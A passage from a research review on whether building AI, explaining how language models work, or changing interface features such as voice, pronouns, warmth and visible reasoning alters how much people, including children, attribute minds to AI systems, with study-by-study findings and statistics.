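| Giving a Lego robot rules (2007–2012) | 16 kindergarten children in two groups | More technical talk about behaviour they had built | Psychological talk about behaviour they watched | The same children watching |
| Building or watching the same kind of robot (2015) | 24 children aged 4 to 7 | Better understanding of how robots respond to their surroundings, in both groups | – | Random assignment, but no untaught group |
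| Teaching PopBots (2018) | 80 children aged 4 to 6 | Robots seemed less bound by rules and more like adults | Whether robots are like people or toys | None |
| Training programs with examples (2021) | 52 children aged 7 to 12 | More doubt that devices would remember them | Whether devices are smart or care | None |
| Programming Alexa for five days (2021) | 47 students aged 11 to 18 | Alexa seemed more intelligent and closer | Whether Alexa is alive or human-like | None |
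| Programming Alexa for two days (2023) | 49 children and parents | Agents seemed more like friends | Whether Alexa is human-like | None |

The dates are those of publication, except for PopBots. Attribution did not fall on most measures, which suggests that building does not simply replace people's knowledge of human beings with knowledge of the machine. Technical language increased fairly consistently, while judgements of intelligence rose in one study, did not change significantly in others and differed by age in the PopBots classrooms. Beliefs about feeling are harder to assess because the researchers rarely asked about them. Druga and Ko's question about whether a device cares came closest, and the answers did not change significantly.

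Children may separate intelligence from feeling early on. Levy and Mioduser cite research in which seven-year-olds thought that robots and computers had a brain but not a heart. Mioduser and Levy describe another study in which children who had more experience with robots, such as building one or owning a robot toy, were more likely to credit a robot with intellectual abilities but only partly with psychological ones. A lesson that makes a robot seem more intelligent doesn't necessarily make it seem more able to suffer.

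The effect of age is hard to isolate, because the youngest children mostly worked with robots and the oldest with Alexa. Some beliefs also differ between age groups even when children have had no lessons in building machines. *Children's Mental Models of AI Reasoning* (Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) studied 106 American pupils in grades 3 to 8. Some thought that AI applied rules, some that it found patterns in data, and some that it could reason simply because it was AI. The last view became less common with each older group and had disappeared by grade 7. A school that taught programming for several years might see the same decline and credit its lessons, unless it compared its pupils with others of the same age who had not taken them.

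The machine may matter as much as the learner. A child who has given a Lego robot two rules knows exactly why it turns at the edge of the paper. A student who has programmed Alexa to multiply knows why it gives that answer, but not how Amazon's software recognises the question or produces the voice, so much of what made Alexa seem clever is still unexplained. Speech may be especially likely to persuade people that a machine thinks. Levy and Mioduser retell an argument that Turkle recorded in 1984 between five-year-old Lucy and her eight-year-old brother Adam about Speak and Spell, a toy that says words for children to type. Adam said that it talked without thinking. Lucy answered that you can't talk if you don't think, and that this was why babies couldn't talk.

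Language models let people build systems they understand less well than ones they program by hand. Someone can set one up as a tutor by writing "be patient and encouraging", without writing any rules like those in the Lego robot. They learn how to get the behaviour they want, but they do it by addressing the system as though it understood instructions. This might lead them to attribute more agency to the model, while training a small model on their own examples might lead them to attribute less. Knowing only that someone has "built an AI" is therefore not enough to predict how their beliefs will change.

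The timing of the tests limits all these comparisons. The children who used PopBots, those who trained programs with Druga and Ko, and both groups who programmed Alexa answered the final questions at the end of the activities, when the lessons were fresh and the teachers were often still present. Their answers therefore can't show whether any changes in belief lasted. Druga and Ko call for research that follows children over time and tests whether they apply what they learn at home and in play. Their own study provides some evidence of transfer to other machines, since the children trained programs and then answered questions about Alexa, Jibo and Cozmo. But it is not a full test, because the children had played with those devices before giving their first answers.

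Lessons learned by building can also go out of date. One seven-year-old in Druga and Ko's study decided that a program had failed to recognise a picture because it was a drawing. That was a sensible explanation for a model trained on a handful of examples, but it would now be wrong about AI in general. Dangol and colleagues warn that existing ways of teaching children about AI encourage some misconceptions about the limits of the newest models. Their own study used coloured-grid puzzles that general-purpose AI had long failed to solve, but OpenAI's o3 model had largely solved them by December 2024. If a child stops believing that AI has a mind because it fails at such puzzles, a later model that solves them gives the child a reason to believe it again.

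## Experiments that explain how the system works

Learning by building mixes practice with explanation, so studies of it can't show the effect of explanation alone. In experiments where people build nothing, a narrator or researcher tells them how a system works, or what it can and can't do, and they then report what they believe. If Weizenbaum was right about explanations, people who learn how a language model produces its replies should see less of a mind in it.

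### Machines, tools or companions

The ratings of 40 capacities discussed earlier come from an experiment in which Chen and colleagues compared a mechanistic explanation of language models with two other ways of presenting them. They randomly assigned the 470 participants, none of whom had a technical background, to four groups of similar size. One group watched no video, and the other three each watched a different video of less than five minutes. Because the assignment was random, differences between the groups are much better evidence of cause than the links found in surveys.

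*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues, 2025), a longer paper on the same experiment, includes the video scripts. The machine video explained how a model repeatedly predicts the next word and how it selects one from several likely ones. It used the example "My favorite summer activity is going to the...", where "summer" helps make "beach" a likely continuation. The tool video listed uses such as summarizing text and gave tips on writing requests. The companion video compared talking to a language model with talking to a close friend, and called the models "social and intelligent beings".

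After the videos, participants gave these average ratings, from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable):

| Capacities rated | No video | Machine | Tool | Companion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 2.89 | 2.80 | 2.90 | 3.37 |
| Body (15) | 1.63 | 1.46 | 1.57 | 2.00 |
| Heart (12) | 2.48 | 2.40 | 2.58 | 3.05 |
| Mind (13) | 4.58 | 4.54 | 4.55 | 5.05 |

The companion video raised the overall average by 0.48 points compared with no video. The machine video lowered it by 0.09, which Chen and colleagues could not distinguish from zero.

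The machine video may have lowered attribution slightly, had no effect, or raised it slightly. Each overall average has a standard error of 0.07, which indicates how much it would vary from one sample to another. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of √(0.07² + 0.07²), or about 0.10. The 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors either side of the difference of −0.09, from −0.28 to 0.10.

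The experiment was too small to settle this. Chen and colleagues chose their group sizes to detect a medium-sized difference. If the true effect were a fall of 0.09 points, they would need roughly 1,100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. But a large effect is unlikely. Even a fall of 0.28 points would be less than 5% of the scale's range, and much smaller than the rise the companion video produced.

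The body ratings fell most, by 0.17 points, although they could have fallen by only 0.63. Chen and colleagues sorted most capacities according to an earlier study of people's judgements, so in this analysis the body group included being conscious and having free will as well as getting hungry. A drop in belief in an AI's consciousness would therefore appear partly in this group. But the interval for the body ratings (about −0.39 to 0.05) also includes zero, so the drop at most justifies a larger experiment.

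### Why the machine video changed so little

Participants may already have thought of language models as machines. Nearly everyone had heard of ChatGPT, and about half had used it a few times but not regularly. If people rely on what they know about humans only when they know nothing else about a system, a short explanation adds little for those who have already heard that chatbots are computer programs.

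The script may also have weakened the video's intended effect. To explain attention, the part of a model that relates words to one another, the narrator asked viewers how they would complete the sentence about summer. The narrator suggested that they might have "paid attention" to certain clues, then said that attention in a language model works similarly. This comparison teaches the idea clearly, but it invites viewers to judge the model's thinking by their own. The video also didn't cover feelings, so viewers could accept all of it without changing their minds about whether a model can be sad.

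By contrast, the companion video made direct claims about empathy and understanding. Chen and colleagues checked whether viewers were just repeating these claims. Compared with the group that saw no video, viewers rated the five capacities mentioned in the video 0.99 points higher and the other 35 capacities 0.39 points higher. They therefore extended the claims to capacities the narrator hadn't mentioned. The drawings may have contributed, since this video showed the model as a robot figure while the other two showed a box labelled "LLM".

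Some viewers of the companion video may have raised their ratings because they guessed what the researchers wanted. But the machine video hinted just as strongly at the opposite answer, and its viewers barely lowered their ratings. Wanting to please the researchers could still have affected the companion group more, because most ratings had more room to rise than to fall.

In the 2026 version of the longer paper, Chen, Kim and colleagues consider two explanations for the companion effect. The video might make a language model seem more human overall, and people then infer its other capacities from that impression. Or people might be able to imagine a being with only some human capacities, and adjust only the ones that seem relevant. The evidence slightly favours the second explanation. People who watched the companion video gave higher ratings for thought and emotion but not for physiological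 capacities, so they seem to have pictured a companion without a body.

### The same ratings with different averages

The two papers report different averages for the same answers from the same 470 people. The group without a video averages 2.89 in the shorter paper and 2.44 in the longer one, and the companion group averages 3.37 and 2.76, respectively.

The overall average is 2.99 in the shorter paper and 2.49 in the longer one because the researchers grouped the capacities differently. In the shorter paper they used body, heart and mind, which averaged 1.66, 2.63 and 4.68 across all participants. For the longer paper they ran a factor analysis on their own data and found cognitive, emotional and physiological groups, which averaged 4.60, 1.75 and 1.12. Both overall averages give each group equal weight, however many capacities it contains, so the physiological group, which almost everyone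 rated near the bottom, lowers the longer paper's average. Comparing a machine average from one paper with a companion average from the other would therefore give a false result, but the comparison within each paper leads to the same conclusion.

### Confidence without a change of mind

People who watched any of the three videos were more confident in their ratings than people who watched none (4.95 against 4.47 on a seven-point scale), although the two groups' ratings were about equally high. A few minutes of information may have made viewers feel better qualified to judge a language model's mental life, even though the machine and tool videos barely touched on it. A lesson could therefore make pupils more confident in a belief without changing it, and researchers would miss this effect if they didn't ask about confidence.

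The machine video did change other opinions. Its viewers felt more positively about language models than people who watched no video (4.98 against 4.48), and were more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted (5.15 against 4.70). Inattention is therefore a poor explanation for their nearly unchanged ratings of the models' minds. These results also count against the assumption that a mechanistic explanation makes people think less of a system.

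### What people did with contradictory answers

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a task in which the participants answered eight difficult factual questions with help from Theta, a fictional language model whose answers the researchers had prepared with GPT-4o. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. In one, Theta said that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then said that the Jamaican government had completely banned diving there.

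Participants also rated ten of the original capacities, and the companion video again raised their ratings. The machine video's effect did not differ detectably from nine months earlier. Across all groups, ratings of cognitive capacities were lower than in 2024 (5.22 against 5.58), while ratings of emotional ones barely changed. Greater familiarity with language models might explain the fall, but the researchers had also begun excluding anyone who used language models more than twice a week, so the two samples weren't quite alike.

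Some participants did the task before rating the models' cognitive capacities, and others rated them first. Those who did the task first gave lower ratings if they had watched the companion video (by 0.42 points) or the tool video (by 0.54 points). Across all four groups, doing the task first made no detectable difference. Seeing Theta contradict itself may have weakened the videos' message, whereas people who probed a chatbot in a study by Tolsdorf and colleagues came to trust it more. However, Theta was unusually unreliable, and the analysis was exploratory.

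The videos hardly affected how often people gave the same answer as Theta, which was about 75% of the time in every group. The exception was contradictory answers, which people who had watched the machine video agreed with 57% of the time, compared with 62% for participants as a whole. For consistent answers, the figures were 87% and 85%. The machine video seems to have made people a little warier of contradictory answers, though it had no clear effect on what minds they saw in language models.

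This wariness did not help participants tell correct answers from incorrect ones, because half of the contradictory answers reached the correct conclusion. Participants as a whole got about 45% of the questions right whether or not Theta contradicted itself. The machine video may have helped people to expect contradictions, since a program that builds a paragraph one word at a time does not necessarily check it against the opening sentence. Expecting them would be a small step towards a mental model of the system.

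### What people hear about a chatbot's motives

In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) told participants before a conversation that a chatbot had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives, but did not explain how it worked. The chatbot was the same whatever participants were told. Those who believed it had caring motives found it more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. These beliefs had a larger effect with a chatbot based on GPT-3 than with a version of ELIZA, perhaps because GPT-3 could respond more flexibly to how users treated it.

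The comparison depends partly on what people came to believe, as well as on what the researchers had told them. Someone who already trusted chatbots might have accepted the story about caring motives more readily, and might have given higher ratings whatever they were told. Still, the study fits the companion result, since in both cases a brief description shaped people's impression of a system whose abilities had not changed. It also suggests that the conversation itself can weaken the effect of a "no motives" description, since a user who has heard that a chatbot wants nothing may find this hard to keep in mind when it asks how their day went.

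### Telling children what a robot lacks

In earlier studies, explaining to children that a robot is a machine often failed to change how they saw it. *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities* (Van Straten, Peter and colleagues, 2020) describes three examples. In one, after children had played with a robot, researchers explained its technology and let them control it, but the children still felt companionship towards it. In another, children attributed feelings and free will to a robot after watching someone program it. In the third, children who heard a robot introduced as a machine credited it with as much thought and emotion as those who heard it introduced as a friend.

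Van Straten and colleagues suggest that these explanations didn't address the belief they were meant to change. A child can believe that a robot has a mind while knowing that people built it, so learning more about how they built it doesn't contradict that belief. The researchers therefore told children directly which human capacities the robot did not have.

Researchers studied 144 Dutch children aged eight and nine, who each spent about 12 minutes with the humanoid robot Nao. Nao chatted, mimed sports for the child to guess, told a fairy tale and danced. An adult interrupted 14 times. For half the children, the adult used these interruptions to explain that robots lack intelligence, self-consciousness, emotions, an identity of their own and an understanding of other people. After the fairy tale, for example, the adult explained that someone had put the story into Nao's computer beforehand.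 The other children heard unrelated remarks, such as that fairy tales often feature dragons and wizards. Nao said the same things to both groups.

The children who heard about Nao's limits saw it as less alive, less human-like and less similar to themselves, and had less of a sense of being with another person. They also trusted it less. But they felt just as close to it as the other children did. This fits Nass and Moon's view that people can keep responding socially whatever they believe, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that the children had enjoyed playing with Nao and nothing the adult said made the games less fun.

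The content of the explanation may not be the only reason this attempt worked. The children heard fourteen reminders during the conversation, rather than one talk before or after it, and the reminders came just when Nao was doing something that might seem intelligent or emotional. The control group rules out the interruptions themselves as the cause, but not the repetition of the message. The children had also heard an adult say repeatedly that Nao had no feelings, so they could easily guess how to answer questions about it. Their closeness to Nao didn't change, which suggests that they weren't simply giving less favourable answers to everything, although the adult had never hinted that they should feel less close.

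In a later experiment with 276 children aged eight to ten, the robot itself told some of them that it was a machine without human psychological capacities. This time both trust and closeness fell, and the analysis linked both declines to a weaker tendency to anthropomorphize the robot. The two experiments differed in who gave the information, what it included and how many children took part, so it is hard to say why closeness fell only in the later one. How close children feel to a robot may depend more on what they believe about it than the first result suggests.

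In another experiment, with 168 children aged seven to ten, those who knew that a person was controlling the Nao robot from a distance saw it as less autonomous and less human-like. They could credit the operator with the robot's choices, much as children who trained programs with Druga and Ko began to credit the programmers. A language model has no hidden operator choosing its words, so an honest explanation can't give people such a simple alternative to crediting the model.

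Van Straten concludes that children may still see a robot as a potential friend regardless of what they know about its limits, according to the University of Amsterdam's (2021) summary of her doctoral thesis. She infers that people who want children to benefit from robots need not deceive them about what robots can do.

Teachers could not simply copy the method for language models. Few people would argue that Nao's programmed fairy tale came from a mind, but whether chatbots feel anything is still disputed. A teacher who told a class 14 times that a chatbot feels nothing would be asking pupils to accept one side of that dispute on authority. Their agreement afterwards would show that they had listened, but not that understanding the mechanism had changed their minds.

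### How long an explanation can last

*Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012) tested whether ordinary users could learn and remember how a complicated system works. The system, AuPair, was an internet radio station that chose songs from a library of more than 36,000. A user could start with one artist and then correct the station's choices, for instance by asking for something more energetic or banning music from the 1980s.

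All 62 participants had a 15-minute introduction to the controls, and half had another 15 minutes on how the system worked. They learned, for example, that AuPair judged artists to be similar by comparing the words people use to describe their music. It gave more weight to words that were common in descriptions of one artist but rare elsewhere. "Guitar" fits most rock bands, so it does little to tell them apart, while a rarer word such as "yodelling" would narrow the search considerably.

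To test participants' mental models and not just their memory of the tutorial, Kulesza and colleagues described six goals and asked which of four actions would best achieve each one. Each answer scored +1 if correct and −1 if wrong, multiplied by the participant's confidence from 1 to 4, so total scores could range from −24 to +24.

The people with the extra explanation scored higher than those who had learned only the controls, both straight after the tutorial and on day five, after using AuPair at home. Neither group's average changed significantly over that time. Hands-on experience that is enough to operate a system may therefore teach people little about how it works, unless something prompts them to find out.

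Five days is a short time, and participants spent some of it using the system they had learned about. The extra tutorial also meant more time with a tutor, so Kulesza and colleagues can't separate the benefit of the explanation from that of a longer lesson. The most important limitation for beliefs about minds is that they measured whether people understood AuPair, not whether anyone thought it had intentions or feelings. Someone could understand how the station compares artists and still say that it "knows" what they like.

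Unlike explanations of language models, the tutorial also taught users something they could apply immediately. A person who knew where the descriptive words came from could choose better ones and hear the result. Kulesza and colleagues found that the participants whose mental models improved most were more likely to get the station working to their satisfaction. Knowing that a chatbot predicts tokens doesn't help someone much when a reply disappoints them, and people probably forget knowledge more easily when they rarely use it.

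### Lessons about AI without programming

Many researchers recommend AI literacy as a remedy for anthropomorphism. AI literacy means understanding what AI can do, how it produces its output and how to judge that output. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes teaching, as a central lesson, that fluent and socially appropriate replies do not demonstrate understanding, feelings or expertise. It also describes a more critical form of AI literacy that Guest and van Rooij developed for psychologists, in which learners question human-like descriptions of AI as well as check its answers.

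Unlike the machine video and what the adult told the children about Nao, the lesson about fluency concerns what counts as evidence. A pupil can learn that "I'm so sorry to hear that" is poor evidence of sympathy without hearing that the system has none, so the teacher need not take a side on whether AI can feel. The lesson also challenges the inference that people seem to make most readily, that something with fluent language has a mind. But it is a recommendation rather than an experimental result, and pupils might accept the principle in class without applying it when a chatbot consoles them.

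Tests of such lessons need to measure the right outcome. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) cites an exploratory study of how AI literacy training affects anthropomorphism and trust in conversational AI. Neither is quite the same as mind attribution. A pupil might stop calling a chatbot "she" but still believe that it understands, or learn to check its claims without changing their beliefs about whether it has feelings.

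A trial of such lessons should also question the same people before and after, as in the experiment described in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). Participants answered questions about AI, read a packet that described an AI system in either human-like or plain language, and then answered again. Another group read articles about severe, large-scale risks from AI, to check that a single reading session could change opinions at all. Without this check, a result of no change could mean either that wording doesn't matter or that the survey was too insensitive to detect its effect. The companion video in Chen and colleagues' experiment similarly showed that a few minutes of video could change the ratings, or at least raise them.

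The questions in that survey cover AI topics in public debate, which are broader than mind attribution. Rewording a description also differs from teaching people how a system works. "The model knows the capital of France" and "the model outputs the capital of France" give a reader equally little information about the mechanism. If the second sentence lowered mind attribution, it would be because it doesn't hint at a mind, not because readers understood the model better.

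### Whether "it predicts the next word" is enough

Telling people that a language model "predicts the next word" does little to help them anticipate its replies. It also describes the model's output but not the calculation that produces it. Humans speak one word at a time too, so people can't tell from the form of the output alone whether there is a mind behind it.

The explanation also leaves out tools, which matter more for current products than for early chatbots. Lin points out that when a product feeds the result of each search or other action into the next request, the system can make decisions as a controller, even though the model is still predicting tokens at each step. Someone who knows only about next-word prediction would not expect a chatbot to look up train times, find that the last train has left and search for a bus. When it does, they may decide the explanation was wrong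 and the system is thinking after all.

An experiment published in 2013 on explaining AI systems to their users compared soundness, or how accurate an explanation is, with completeness, or how much of the system it covers. Completeness mattered more for people's mental models. The experiment predates chatbots based on language models, but it gives some reason to prefer a simplified account of the whole product to a precise account of one step.

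A fuller explanation could lead people to attribute more agency to an AI system. It would have to mention that a product may store information between conversations, use tools and revise its next step based on a result. Many listeners would summarize this as remembering, acting and planning. In Lin's terms, people can separate competence at a task from agency, but a layperson who learns that a system books a trip by breaking it into steps may not. The students who learned to program Alexa also rated it as more intelligent afterwards.

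The same explanation might lead people to attribute less experience to the model. A user who reads "I'm so happy for you" may take it as a sign of feeling. If they learn that developers trained the model partly on people's judgements of which replies were better, they may see that the warm tone could come from people having preferred replies like it. This would weaken one reason for thinking that the model feels something, though it wouldn't show that the model feels nothing.

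However, training on human feedback can explain away a chatbot's kindness or seem to explain how the chatbot became kind, depending on how someone describes it. Of Chen and colleagues' three videos, only the companion video mentioned human feedback, and it presented this training as the way a model develops "the ability to show empathy and compassion". The machine video, which was supposed to explain how models work, left it out.

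A fuller explanation could therefore lead people to attribute more agency and less experience to an AI system, with little change in the average of the two. To test this, researchers could give one group the sentence about next-word prediction, another an account of training, tools and stored information, and a third an explanation of something else. They could then ask about agency and experience separately, and ask each group to predict what the system will do. Only the accuracy of those predictions would show whether the longer account had given people a better mental model or just more words to describe the system.

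## Experiments that change the interface

People encounter a system's interface every time they use it, including after a lesson about the system has ended. Designers can use the interface to show what an algorithm has done. They can also add or remove features that suggest a mind, such as a voice.

### Showing people what a feed hides

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues built FeedVis, an application that let Facebook users compare their news feed with everything their friends had posted (*I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, 2015). They tried it with 40 people in and around Champaign, Illinois, recruited to roughly match the US population in gender, age, race and socioeconomic status.

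Before opening FeedVis, participants said whether a public post by an imaginary friend would appear in their feed. Twenty-five of the 40 thought it definitely would, because they didn't know that Facebook filtered the feed. If they missed a post, they assumed they had scrolled too quickly or hadn't visited often enough.

FeedVis then showed participants two columns. The left one had everything their friends had posted in the past week or less, and the right one had only the posts that Facebook had put in their feed. Those posts had a blue background in both columns, so the hidden ones stood out in white on the left. Another view sorted friends by the share of their posts that appeared in the feed, from "rarely shown" (up to 10%) to "mostly shown" (at least 90%). Participants could also move friends and posts between categories to create the feed they would have preferred.

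The white gaps contradicted the theory that every post appears. They also led 11 of the 25 people to realize that they had been wrong about friends whose posts they never saw. Seven had assumed that these friends didn't post, and a few had thought that a friend had left Facebook. Some had concluded that a friend was hiding posts from them because the two weren't close enough.

After seeing the display, participants attributed missing posts to Facebook's choices instead of their friends'. One asked, "Do they choose what they think is the best for me to see?" People can start attributing the intention to the company instead of a friend without ever having thought that the feed had a mind.

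Nineteen of the 40 participants were dissatisfied or angry when they saw what they had missed. But 21 came to appreciate the filter during the session, often because the hidden posts were things like birthday greetings between other people. On average, participants moved 43% of their friends to a different category but only 17% of the posts.

FeedVis showed what the algorithm had done without explaining how. Participants invented theories about the pattern and revised them as they looked, but Eslami and colleagues left those theories for later work. The clearest change was therefore in participants' belief that the feed shows everything.

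Two to six months later, the researchers emailed the participants, and 30 replied. Twenty-one said they had started trying to influence what they saw, for example by sorting posts by date or liking a friend's posts to see more of them. Twenty-four were at least as satisfied with the feed as before, and six were less satisfied, including a woman who had stopped using Facebook because she felt lied to. Another participant still kept in mind that friends might not have seen a post, and so felt "less snubbed" when it got little response.

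The replies are weaker evidence about the group as a whole. People who had forgotten the study were probably less likely to answer, and the email asked what they had changed "in light of what you learned in our study" and suggested examples. There was also no control group. Still, people would plausibly remember that the feed has a filter, because this is a single fact they can check by visiting a friend's page.

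Ordinary use had not taught most participants that Facebook filtered their feeds. Those who knew about the filter had not been on Facebook noticeably longer than those who didn't, but they opened it more often (27 times a day on average, compared with 7), and all of them had adjusted their feed settings. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group also knew. Facebook showed these managers how many people each post reached, so the interface they already used displayed some of the filter's effects.

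### A voice and the word "I"

Users can't compare a chatbot's reply with an unfiltered original, so experiments on chatbots have mostly varied how human the system seems. Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024), in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, asked 2,165 US adults to use a simulated language model. It replied either in text or in text and speech, and called itself either "I" or "the system".

Adding speech made the system seem more human and led people to rate its information as more accurate, although an answer is no more likely to be true when spoken. The system's use of "I" raised ratings of accuracy and lowered ratings of risk, but in only one context.

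In *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026) varied the same two features with 1,530 US adults aged 18 to 78. Speech again raised both anthropomorphism and perceived accuracy, while "I" had no overall effect. Gen Z (ages 18 to 26) found the system less human-like than older generations did, trusted it less and thought it less accurate. But the researchers found no sign that speech affected one generation more than another.

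The difference between generations is harder to interpret than the effect of speech because researchers can't randomly assign age. It also seems to conflict with the Polish survey, in which older people were slightly more sceptical about ChatGPT's consciousness, but the studies measured different things. The American participants rated how competent, human-like, natural, conscious and lifelike a simulated system was, and someone could rate it low on most of these without having a firm view on consciousness.

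The same mixture makes it hard to tell which kind of mind people attribute to a system that speaks. "Competent" is closer to agency and "conscious" is closer to experience, while "natural" may just describe the voice, so a rise in overall anthropomorphism doesn't show that people thought the system could feel. Participants in the speech condition could read each answer as well as hear it, so the result may not hold for a voice assistant without a screen.

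The pronoun may matter little because a chatbot that calls itself "the system" still answers questions and gives advice. When it writes "The system is so sorry to hear that," it still expresses sympathy, which may be a stronger sign of a mind than the word "I".

### Expressed emotion

*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 2,000 exchanges between people and language models. A model's warmth and cognitive empathy (recognising what someone else thinks or feels) predicted how human it seemed, how much people trusted it and how close they felt to it. Competence also predicted trust and closeness, but not how human the model seemed. People might therefore trust a very capable chatbot with a dry manner without seeing it as much like a person. A four-week trial has tested whether a warm manner has lasting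 effects.

*Tools and methods to study and replicate experiments addressing human social cognition* (Marchesi, De Tommaso and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which people in Italy and Singapore watched three short documentary clips beside iCub, the child-sized robot from the InStance test. Participants took half of the test before the clips and the other half afterwards.

For some participants, iCub behaved in a human-like way. It greeted them, asked their name, made eye contact and reacted to the clips with expressions of sadness, awe or happiness. An experimenter secretly controlled the robot during the greeting, and an actor had recorded its voice. For others, iCub announced that it was calibrating itself, made repetitive movements and beeped at the moments when the human-like version showed emotion. Its cameras were off, so it couldn't make eye contact.

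These were the average scores, with higher numbers showing a stronger preference for descriptions that mention mental states:

| Country | iCub's behaviour | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Human-like | 41.72 | 54.08 | +12.36 |
| Italy | Machine-like | 43.41 | 44.97 | +1.56 |
| Singapore | Human-like | 42.77 | 48.62 | +5.85 |
| Singapore | Machine-like | 43.89 | 43.01 | −0.88 |

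A few minutes with the human-like robot made people more likely to describe it in terms of mental states. The increase in Singapore was about half that in Italy, though the difference was not statistically significant. Marchesi and colleagues conclude that the effect generalizes across continents. This is reasonable for the direction of the effect, but it is less certain that the size generalizes too.

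The mechanical robot beeped, talked about its own calibration, and did almost everything else a designer might do to remind people that it was a machine, but scores hardly changed. Participants had started on the mechanical side of the scale, so these reminders may only have confirmed what they already thought. The machine video in Chen and colleagues' experiment had similarly little effect.

The experiments can't show which human-like feature mattered, because the robot's greeting, eye contact and emotional reactions were tested together. The human-like and mechanical behaviours were also studied in separate experiments, and in Singapore the people who met the mechanical robot were about eight years older on average. The groups' similar scores beforehand make this less worrying. The InStance test covers many kinds of mental states, so the rise in scores could mean that people thought iCub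 was following the film, enjoying it, or both.

### What a chatbot says about itself

In *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI*, Kang, Yun and colleagues (2025) studied how it affects readers when a chatbot discusses whether it is conscious. They used 99 passages from conversations with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Three researchers scored every passage from 1 to 5 on eight features, including emotion, empathy, knowledge, logical reasoning and self-reflection. Then 123 people in South Korea, who knew that an AI had produced the text, rated how conscious the AI seemed in each passage.

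Kang and colleagues ran a separate regression on each person's 99 ratings to estimate how much each feature mattered when the others stayed the same. The features predicted the ratings of 82 people reliably enough to use. Self-reflection was a significant predictor for 39 of them and emotion for 35, mostly of higher ratings. Knowledge was a significant predictor for 39, mostly of lower ratings. So passages full of facts tended to make the model seem less conscious, even though they might make it seem more intelligent.

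Readers differed widely in ways the averages don't show. Kang and colleagues sorted the 82 people into seven groups, and fluent writing raised perceived consciousness in one group but lowered it in another. People in the second group may have found polished prose suspicious. A designer who made a chatbot's language plainer could therefore make it seem less conscious to some users and more conscious to others.

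The result for self-reflection follows partly from how the researchers defined it. They defined it as recognizing oneself as a distinct entity and gaining insight into one's inner states, and a passage that appears to do this will almost inevitably seem more conscious. They also didn't write two versions of the same reply. Passages high in self-reflection were probably answers to questions about Claude, while those high in knowledge were answers to questions about something else, so the topic may explain part of the difference.

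The passage ratings measured whether Claude seemed conscious. At the end, Kang and colleagues also asked the 123 participants how likely it was that Claude really had subjective consciousness. Fifty-seven chose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and 11 chose the lowest answer. American surveys in 2024 found much less belief, but their respondents hadn't just read 99 passages by a chatbot, many of which may have been about its inner life.

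People who reported knowing more about language models gave higher answers to this last question (a correlation of 0.34), and so did those who used chatbots more often (0.31). Weizenbaum would have expected the opposite, but this doesn't show that knowledge increases belief, because people who find AI minds plausible may read more about the technology.

A chatbot's denials can also suggest that it has a mind. *I Am the One and Only, Your Cyber BFF* (2024) gives the example of a chatbot saying that, for an AI like itself, "happiness is not the same as for a human like you". This discloses that the chatbot is an AI, but it also implies that the AI has an identity and can assess its own feelings. Researchers could test how much such statements matter by giving people the same conversation with a claim of consciousness, a denial or neither, then asking separately what the chatbot seems to be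 and what they believe it is.

### Visible reasoning

Some chatbots display intermediate text before the final answer, often under a label such as "thinking". There seems to be little experimental evidence on whether this changes how much people attribute a mind to the chatbot. Kang and colleagues' findings suggest that the effect may depend on what the text contains. Remarks like "Wait, I'm not sure about that" look like self-reflection, which was among the strongest predictors in their study, whereas a calculation shows logical reasoning, which was not.

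Visible reasoning might also raise people's belief in a system's agency more than their belief in its capacity for experience, because they watch it compare options and change course. A fair experiment would show everyone the same final answer and vary only what came before it: nothing, a neutral progress bar, a plain list of steps, or a reasoning trace written as an inner monologue. Comparing the last two would separate the effect of seeing the steps from the effect of their wording.

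*The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) studies the effect of showing users several answers to the same request. Most chatbots give only one, which hides the many others the model could have produced. This approach is closer to FeedVis than visible reasoning is, because it shows users some of what the interface normally leaves out.

Seeing several answers to the same question would challenge the idea that a chatbot has one settled opinion. If someone asks whether to accept a job and gets two replies in favour and one against, they can't easily treat any one of them as what the chatbot really thinks. However, people can also list arguments on both sides, so a user might conclude that the chatbot is undecided.

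### Describing systems without human terms

Designers also choose the words around a chatbot, from the product description to the labels on its buttons. *Mirages* (2023) argues that the language people use to describe a system can affect how humanlike it seems more than the system's output does. Two large experiments found little support for this, at least over a single session.

Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, invented 16 products in eight pairs, including a shopping assistant and a surveillance drone. They wrote two short pitches for each product, one in human-like terms and one in plainer terms. The human-like pitches used four kinds of wording, in which the system might "know" things, "choose" things, have "neurons" or "tell" the user something. The 954 participants saw one product in each pair described in human-like terms and the other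 in plainer terms. They were asked which product they would trust more, which they thought would work better for its users, or both questions in turn.

When asked about their own trust, people chose the product with the human-like description 51% of the time, which Inie and colleagues could not distinguish from an even split. Preferences varied by product, and the human-like description had an advantage for personal assistants. But participants often based their choice on the product itself. One wrote, "I would trust AI more to transport goods than people."

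The result counts against the claim that human-like wording generally makes people trust a product, but it is not direct evidence about mind attribution, because the experiment included no question about whether the products had minds. People may have attributed more thought to a system that "knows" their tastes and still trusted it no more, since a system that knows a lot about them could also seem intrusive.

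The reading experiment in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* tested wording more broadly. It ran between January and May 2026 with 815 participants. The packets described either language models or recommendation systems, in human-like or plain language. For example, the human-like version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think", while the plain version said that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them.

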